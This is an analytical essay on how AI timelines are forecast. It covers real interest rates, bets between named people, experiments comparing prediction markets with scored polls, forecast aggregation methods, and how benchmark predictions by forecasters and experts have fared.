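There are good reasons not to read the rise in real rates as a sign of what investors expect from AI. American prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, according to aktiencheck.de's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December, which alone lifts real rates. The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation either. The ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between November 6 and 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting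 a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That same month, investors sold off AI shares and worried about a slowdown in AI investment, according to *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

Economists have also looked at how interest rates move around AI news, which is a better test than the overall trend. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. Under the simple version of the theory, good news about AI progress should have raised yields.

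Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found something similar for the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the changes in three-day windows around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about AI models therefore doesn't seem to have caused the rise, unless investors took in that news at other times.

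If the theory is right, investors responded to better AI by expecting slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. It would be strange to draw that conclusion from a successful product launch, and several economists have proposed other explanations. One is that AI gains may go to wealthy households that save most of what they earn. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that investors were lowering their growth forecasts. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Kung and Paron think AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

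The most damaging objection comes from a later model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The rate may fall because the people who set the price of safe bonds don't own the AI companies and want to save more because they expect to lose their wages. In Maresca's model from the year before, rates rose to between 10% and 16%. Since plausible assumptions can produce either result, it's hard to treat a low rate as proof that investors doubt AI.

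Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so even if only a minority became rich, its reluctance to save would raise interest rates. They also doubted that 30% growth could happen without most people benefiting. The disagreement depends on who holds safe bonds and what those people expect for themselves, and neither can be inferred from the bond price.

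Halperin still interprets interest rates much as he did in 2023. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what it would be if investors believed in 30% growth. He also conceded that it would be hard to tell an expectation of 5% growth from one of 2% or 3%. His reading seems about right. Interest rates are some evidence that investors as a whole don't expect explosive growth soon, but very little evidence about HLMI, which could exist for years before employers adopted it.

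By the rule of thumb that Chow and colleagues used, the rise in interest rates since 2022 would have cut the value of that long-term bond fund by about a third. Someone who bet against the fund because they expected short AI timelines would have made money, quite possibly for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

### Bets between named people

Two people who bet with each other can choose terms that avoid some of these problems. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 immediately, since Yudkowsky couldn't use the money after the end of the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

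This makes the bet a loan, at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in a surviving 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom. He would break even at 35% if he discounted later money by 2% a year, and at 6% if he discounted it by 5%. If a bank would have lent him the money at less than 5.5% above inflation, the bank loan was the better deal however sure he was of doom. The terms therefore reflect his patience and his credit as much as his beliefs. The bet also isn't directly about when AGI will arrive, because he has to pay if it arrives in 2028 and goes well.

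Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made a bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

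Considering only the money, Brundage should accept the bet only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. But he may have accepted worse odds than his own estimate justified because he wanted a public test with clear terms. An accepted bet is therefore also an imperfect measure of belief, particularly when the stakes are small compared with the publicity.

Early in 2025 Vasco Grilo, who doubts short timelines, posted an open bet on the Effective Altruism Forum. He would pay $10,000 in January 2025 dollars if Metaculus' question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and receive the same amount if it didn't. When few people showed interest, he suggested that they probably didn't believe in short timelines.

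One forum user replied that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to go badly, in which case winning $10,000 would be of little use. He suggested that Grilo pay first and get his money back with interest in 2029. He would have refused to return $20,000 but said he would start to consider $15,000, which amounts to a loan at about 11% a year. Another user pointed out that the Metaculus question measures the time from "weak AGI" to superintelligence, so a dispute about weak AGI could prevent a clear ruling on superintelligence.

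Grilo answered that a later deadline could make up for the risk of not being paid. If someone has a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of collecting when she wins, her average profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. A later deadline can make up for moderate doubts about collecting, but it can't help someone who is sure she won't be around to collect.

At even money, a person with *k* = 0.5 should accept this bet only if she thinks superintelligence by 2028 is more than 67% likely. With *k* = 0.2, the threshold is 83%. Someone who thinks it is 75% likely can therefore consistently refuse if her *k* is low enough. She may also not have $10,000 to spare, or not want to worry for four years about whether a stranger will pay.

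A refusal to bet is weak evidence of insincerity, mainly because most people turn down large bets with strangers whatever the subject. Suppose 95% of people who believe in short timelines would refuse Grilo's offer, and 99% of people who only claim to believe in them would also refuse. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a given person is insincere should raise that to only 51% after a refusal. If the person accepts, the observer should conclude there is an 83% chance that they are sincere.

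## Comparisons of the three ways of asking

A handful of private wagers is too few to show whether betting produces better forecasts than asking people. Testing that takes hundreds of questions and random assignment. No experiment seems to have done this for AI timelines, or to have compared all three ways of asking on any subject. The best evidence comes from geopolitics, and most of it compares prediction markets with scored polls, both of which resemble betting.

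From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership within four months. The Good Judgment Project, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers and used the tournament to run experiments.

### Markets against scored polls

The psychologist Pavel Atanasov led the first large experiment of this kind, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Over two seasons, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the project assigned each person at random to a market, a poll in which people worked alone, or a poll in which they worked in teams of up to 15. Superforecasters took no part. Traders competed on play-money earnings, and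 poll forecasters on Brier scores.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the combined probability further from 50%, team polls beat the market, most clearly early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent. He also reported that about twenty questions were enough to give someone a useful track record, while people who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably better at forecasting it. The second finding is a problem for markets because traders have to judge when they know more than others.

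The market's design turned out to explain part of its defeat. Its traders had to find one another through an order book. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, compared that arrangement with Hanson's automated market maker, which always offers a price. They used 147 questions and randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders. The automated market scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245, and the order book did worst on questions with few traders. (The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale of the earlier tables.)

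In the tournament's last season, the project ran automated markets alongside team polls on 136 questions, once with ordinary forecasters and once with an elite group who had finished in the top 2% of their condition in an earlier season.

| Brier score | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, weighted and made more extreme | 0.203 | 0.156 |

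Overall, the fully processed polls beat the markets by about 0.015, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Elite forecasters beat ordinary ones by about 0.045, even though the ordinary groups were three times as large. The elite results are weaker evidence about method because many of these forecasters chose which system to join. Pushing the elite market's prices away from 50% in the same way as the polls improves its score from 0.173 to 0.161, which removes most of the gap between the elite market and the elite polls.

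### Asking traders what they believe

In its third season, the Good Judgment Project had 535 traders state a probability each time they placed an order. They earned nothing for the accuracy of these probabilities, so they were in effect answering opinion questions while holding a stake in the outcome. The comparison is unusually direct because the prices and the stated beliefs came from the same people at the same time.

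The traders seem to have taken the extra question seriously. They accepted a price that was unfavorable by their own stated probability in only 16% of orders. The researchers then combined the traders' beliefs on 113 yes-or-no questions and compared them with the market price.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.249 |
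| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, made more extreme | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The researchers gave each forecaster a weight, from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised the weights to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. They had set this procedure using data from an earlier year, so they weren't fitting it to the answers.

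The final difference between beliefs and prices is small, equivalent to assigning the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and could be due to chance (p = 0.15). There is stronger evidence that averaging the beliefs with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone (p = 0.004). The traders evidently knew things that their trades had not incorporated into the prices.

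Prices did better than beliefs shortly before a question closed, but worse when months remained. In the researchers' regression, the crossover comes about three months before closing, assuming no gap between the best offers to buy and to sell. The early advantage of beliefs came mostly from better discrimination. This counts against the explanation that traders don't want to tie up funds for long, which should make early prices miscalibrated. Adding the beliefs of traders whose orders found no match didn't help either, so it isn't clear what the price was missing. Extending the three-month crossover to questions about the 2040s would be rash.

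This experiment has two limitations. The traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so their answers may have been better than those of people surveyed without a market. Its questions also come from one of the two seasons covered by *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, so its results and that paper's don't independently confirm each other.

### Why an average is too cautious

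The researchers improved a forecast by pushing it towards 0 or 100%. A small example shows why this can work.

Suppose three forecasters want to know whether a company will release a new AI model this year, and they start from a 50% chance. Each receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and the clues are independent. A forecaster whose clue points to a release says 70%, and one whose clue points the other way says 30%. All three are perfectly calibrated, but their average isn't:

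| Clues pointing to a release | Average forecast | How often a release follows | Recalibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 57% | 70% | 69% |
| 1 | 43% | 30% | 31% |
| 0 | 30% | 7% | 7% |

When all three clues point to a release, the group has three reasons to say yes, although each forecaster has only one. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 343 to 27, or 93%. Averaging the forecasts can't produce that figure, because an average is never higher than the highest individual forecast, which here is 70%.

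The last column applies the formula that the Good Judgment Project used:

recalibrated forecast = *p*^*a* ÷ (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

Here *p* is the average and *a* sets the strength of the correction. An *a* of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and the table uses 3. In this example, the expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.21 for a single forecaster, 0.19 for the simple average, and 0.16 for the recalibrated average.

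*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) argues that the correction helps because forecasters hold different pieces of information. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) add that random mistakes also pull the average towards the middle. If the evidence justifies 95%, for example, a careless forecaster can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by far more. They found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling such noise, while markets and more complex methods also reduced bias and drew out information scattered among forecasters.

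Recalibration can also make a forecast worse. If the three forecasters had all seen the same clue, 70% would be the right answer, and raising it to 93% would give an expected Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The right value of *a* therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and researchers have to estimate it from past questions. The project used 2 for the traders' individual beliefs, 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite teams. Teams needed less correction, presumably because their members had already shared what they knew.

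For AI timelines, nobody can estimate *a* from past HLMI forecasts, and forecasts from researchers who read the same papers may need little correction. Setting *a* to 1.5 anyway would leave the median date unchanged, but it would lower a 20% chance of HLMI by some year to 11% and raise an 80% chance by a later year to 89%. For someone worried about early arrival, a correction that may not be justified would almost halve the estimated risk.

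### Does real money help?

Everyone in the Good Judgment Project's markets traded play money, so we don't know whether real money would have made the markets more accurate. In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared predictions of American football games on the real-money exchange TradeSports and the play-money site NewsFutures, and found them about equally accurate. The researchers suggested that real money may better motivate people to look for information, while play money may give more influence to those who forecast well, since nobody can bring a fortune to the site.

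*Prediction Without Markets* (2010) found that a football betting market was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts. But football is an easy subject for this test because fans can all see the same statistics and betting odds. Money might matter more when information is harder to find, as it often is with AI. Atanasov also said that strong cash incentives and thousands of traders might have helped the markets in his experiment.

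Recent comparisons with the large real-money exchanges don't settle this. In Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, superforecasters scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 on 25 central bank decisions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, and it compared a selected group with whoever chose to trade. Servan-Schreiber's *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026) reports a calibration error below one percentage point across 1,141 markets on Hypermind. But those markets go back to 2014, before Polymarket or Kalshi existed, so the platforms can't all have answered the same questions. Platforms that are equally well calibrated on different questions can still differ greatly in how well their forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

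The 2024 American presidential election is one question that prediction markets, bookmakers and poll-based models all forecast. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) averaged their daily Brier scores over the final month, on the 0-to-1 scale. Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, with the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers in between, while the poll-based models were outliers. A steady forecast of 59% for Donald Trump would have scored about the same as Polymarket, and 57% about the same as Kalshi. Because all the daily scores depend on one national result, they can't show whether 59% was a better forecast than 57% or just a luckier one.

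### What betting itself adds

In the experiment with traders' beliefs, the market price outperformed the simple average by 0.056. Discarding stale answers closed 0.034 of that gap, and weighting answers by track record more than closed the rest. Better aggregation can therefore explain all of the market's apparent advantage over just asking.

Scoring is still useful, because the project needed the scores from people's earlier answers to set the weights. Scored polls also seem better than markets at showing who has lasting skill, at least among ordinary forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues found that the correlation between forecasters' rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 for poll participants and 0.20 for traders. Traders' rankings may be less stable because one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for a whole season.

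Nobody has measured how much scoring and feedback improve the individual answers in these comparisons. People in both the markets and the polls competed for a place on a leaderboard and learned how the questions turned out, so there was no unscored group to compare them with. Cash rewards for accuracy can't explain how well they did, because the project paid everyone who was active enough the same amount, usually a $250 gift card. Mellers et al. reported in 2014 that calibration and discrimination both improved with training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best performers together), none of which requires a market.

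AI Impacts' survey can't yet use most of these improvements. Its respondents answer once, so there are no stale forecasts to discard, and the published HLMI date gives no extra weight to people with good forecasting records. AI Impacts could build such records from the survey's narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, if it could link people's answers across rounds. Until someone does that, the finding that "just asking" can match a market doesn't apply to the survey's HLMI date.

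### 2032, 2042 and 2050

Three current forecasts seem to offer a direct comparison of ways of asking about AI. AI Impacts' survey gives 2042 for HLMI. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 for AGI. Metaculus' community forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 in July 2026.

| | AI Impacts | LEAP | Metaculus |
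|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2042 | 2050 | October 2032 |
| Milestone | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | One system passes four tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car |
| Respondents | Researchers who publish at leading AI venues; 1,580 in the whole round | Members of an expert panel | About 1,900 users of a public site |
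| When asked | 2024 | April and May 2026 | Continuously; reading from July 2026 |
| Way of asking | Opinion question | Forecast of when most panelists will agree that AGI exists | Scored poll |
| What the date means | Year when the averaged curves reach 50%, if science continues undisturbed | Median year if AGI arrives before 2100 | Median forecast, with recent forecasts counting more |

Three dates are too few to show whether people forecast earlier dates when they have a score at stake, because the milestone, the respondents and the date of asking also differ between the methods.

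The wording alone could produce the 18-year gap between the dates. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labor was 56 years later than the one for HLMI, even though the way of asking was the same. LEAP's definition also refers to occupations, which may lead respondents to think of the same hard cases that make the date for full automation so late. Even specialists read these definitions differently. For example, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore adoption.

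Neither HLMI nor LEAP's AGI is clearly the harder milestone. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labor, while LEAP's AGI has to do better than about nine in ten professionals. A system could pass Metaculus's four tests and still be unable to do many jobs.

LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. The median panelist gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if AGI arrives at all gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the year with an unconditional 50% chance must be later. AI Impacts' question assumes only that science continues undisturbed, not that HLMI will arrive.

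The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so a survey from 2024 may differ a lot from what the same researchers would say in 2026. LEAP's question is partly an expectation question, because the answer depends on when most panelists agree that AGI has arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most panelists will take ten years to accept it should answer 2050.

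Differences in definition don't fully explain the results either. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A fair comparison would need to spread those differences of opinion evenly across the ways of asking, and randomly assigning people to each one does this.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

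A researcher could recruit one sample of AI experts, assign them at random to three groups, and ask about the same milestones in each. For a robot that can fold a basket of mixed laundry as quickly as a person by the end of 2027, the groups would differ only in this way:

| Group | Question | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | How likely is it that a robot will do this by then? | Fixed fee |
| Expectation | What will the opinion group's median answer be? | Fee depends on the squared error of the guess |
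| Betting-style | How likely is it that a robot will do this by then? | Fee depends on the Brier score |

All three groups would read the same definition, with a named judge and a deadline less than two years away. The average fee should be about the same in each group, so that no group works harder because it is paid more. The expectation group is also paid for accuracy, so half of it could receive a fixed fee instead, to show whether the question or the payment changes the answers. Nobody should see other people's forecasts, and nobody should learn any results until everyone has answered.

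The researcher would also have to choose one method of combining answers in advance and use it for every group. Comparing a simple average of opinions with a recalibrated average of scored forecasts would repeat the mistake that made markets look better than polls. Traders in a market could be a fourth group, but trading would combine their beliefs in its own way, so they should also state those beliefs directly.

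The hard part of an experiment would be finding enough AI milestones. The traders' recalibrated beliefs were more accurate than the prices by 0.017 on 113 questions, which were too few to rule out chance. If AI milestones are about as noisy, an experiment would need roughly 430 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. With 60 milestones, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.045 or more, the size of the gap between elite and ordinary forecasters. The outcomes of AI milestones also tend to be correlated, which raises the number needed.

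Each group could also forecast when HLMI will arrive, using its assigned method. If the opinion group said 2042 and the betting-style group said 2036, the researcher would know immediately how much the method changed the forecast, allowing for sampling error. The short-term milestones would later provide some evidence about which group to believe. AI Impacts already assigns its respondents to question formats at random, so it could try a small version of this in its next round.

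## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Nobody has run that experiment, but many short-term forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. Most concern benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare their systems. Nearly all come from scored polls, so they are little help in choosing between polls, markets and expectation questions. They are better evidence on whether people underestimate how fast AI will progress.

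| Project | Forecasters | When they answered | What accuracy earned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests on Hypermind | 60 to 70 paid forecasters in the first round | 2021 and 2022 | A share of $5,000 per benchmark, under a proper scoring rule |
| XPT | 169 experts and superforecasters | June to October 2022 | Rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasons |
| Metaculus | Users of a public site | July 2022 | Points |
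| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers | Around the end of 2024 | A place on a leaderboard |
| LEAP | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Since mid-2025 | Rewards for accuracy |
| ESPAI | Researchers who publish at leading AI venues | 2023 and 2024 | Nothing |

### Mathematics three years early

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who does machine learning research at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached by the end of June in each of the next four years. These are the first results, from *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022):

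| Benchmark | Forecast for 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing what happens in a video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened, and the forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. If such ranges were well calibrated and the four benchmarks were independent, two or more results would fall outside them about 5% of the time.

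That calculation depends on a coincidence. The 50.3% came from Minerva, whose developers announced it on the same day the forecasts resolved. The previous best score was about 7%. If the announcement had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and MMLU might have been the only miss. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of four forecasts about a third of the time. But the forecasters would still have been wrong about mathematics, because they thought a score like Minerva's was three years away.

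The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. Neither fact seems to explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster who took part, thought a wider range might have kept his MMLU forecast from missing, but very probably not his MATH forecast. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which could enter any range. Minerva's 2022 score on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

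Steinhardt guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. He had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and his colleagues seemed more cautious than he was. Those colleagues had not registered any forecasts, but later accounts have treated his guess as a finding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters. Sarma and colleagues write that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, though nobody had measured it in the first year.

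### The same questions on two platforms

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared his forecasts for mid-2023 with those on Metaculus and Hypermind. All the forecasts dated from July or August 2022, after Minerva's release. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus users gave similar forecasts, which he judged slightly better than his.

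Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored higher than almost every score they had thought possible. They had a month longer than the other forecasters to look at the evidence.

Hypermind offered money while Metaculus offered points, so the money didn't make up for the other differences between the platforms. One Hypermind forecaster suggested that people there knew less about AI, and that seeing the current score next to the question may have lowered their forecasts. He had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Employees and outside testers often have the best information about the next model, but their confidentiality agreements keep it out of polls and markets.

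A question's rules for what counts can also matter as much as the forecast. Soon after the second round, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that should count, because a program can find some answers by trying a thousand possibilities. The gap between 69.6% and 84.3% is larger than many of the errors that people cite as evidence of poor forecasting.

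Two good forecasts in one year aren't enough to show that Metaculus is reliable about AI. On another question, its users probably predicted too late a date. In mid-2022 they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about seven years, around 2029, having just shortened their estimate from ten years. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, although the question may have set stricter conditions.

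### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

Participants in the XPT stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

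| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The averages for the benchmarks are probably the chances that each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, a perfectly calibrated group would average 50% over many questions, not 100%, because results should fall above its median forecast as often as below it. The experts' 21.4% for MATH would then put the real score at their 79th percentile, which is a little high but not very surprising. For the superforecasters, it would be at the 91st percentile.

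The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If they were independent, calibrated experts would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and calibrated superforecasters would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. If the outcomes always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single observation, and the chances would be about one in four for the experts and one in ten for the superforecasters. All four depended on progress in language models, so the actual chances are somewhere in between. The superforecasters were probably too cautious about AI, but the evidence that the experts were too cautious is weaker.

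The superforecasters were cautious partly because they had missed a recent result. Steinhardt found that their early forecasts of the 2024 score on MATH gave only a 5% chance of exceeding 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts forecast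 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

The AI and climate experts both expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts' accuracy to their expertise, since they may just have been more willing to forecast change in a field where a lot of it happened.

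Well-educated members of the public did much worse than experts and superforecasters. But the typical member of either group did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

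Forecasters are right to expect little change on most subjects. *FutureEval spring results* reports that about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve as "no". People who have done well on such questions may also expect little change on AI benchmarks, where this has made their forecasts less accurate.

### A better year for benchmarks

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, asked its readers around the end of 2024 for forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through X or a newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical even of AI researchers.

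They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 111 and 149 people did so for each question.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
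| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

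On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. (Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share for that row may be out of date.) This is the best evidence so far that people can forecast AI benchmarks a year ahead without systematically underestimating progress.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors offset each other when the two groups were combined.

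The forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points, partly because some expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held the scores down, since other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59% of 138 problems that models often failed, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Such faults limit the score a model can reach, so a forecast of 88% may have been too high for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities.

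Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue growth. OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion starting figure was already four months old, and the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Even tripling $6.4 billion, the growth that the more optimistic respondents expected, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow; it hardly rose.

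The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result.

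A year of results didn't favor either side of the argument about timelines. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast benchmark scores with similar accuracy (p = 0.39). Someone can forecast those scores well and still be wrong about what they imply for HLMI. The AI Digest is running the survey again for 2026, but nobody can score it fully until the year is over.

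### Early results from LEAP

In late 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey on December 20 and soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

The five-year error was measured on a hard set of only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. One reader pointed out that before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and that between them they had solved three different ones. The score therefore exaggerates how suddenly AI improved. The forecast was still wrong, because the question depends on the best score that any model achieves, even if that score is partly luck.

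In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, published his own forecasts alongside the results. He predicted scores of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro and 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best FrontierMath score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

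LEAP also asked about a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

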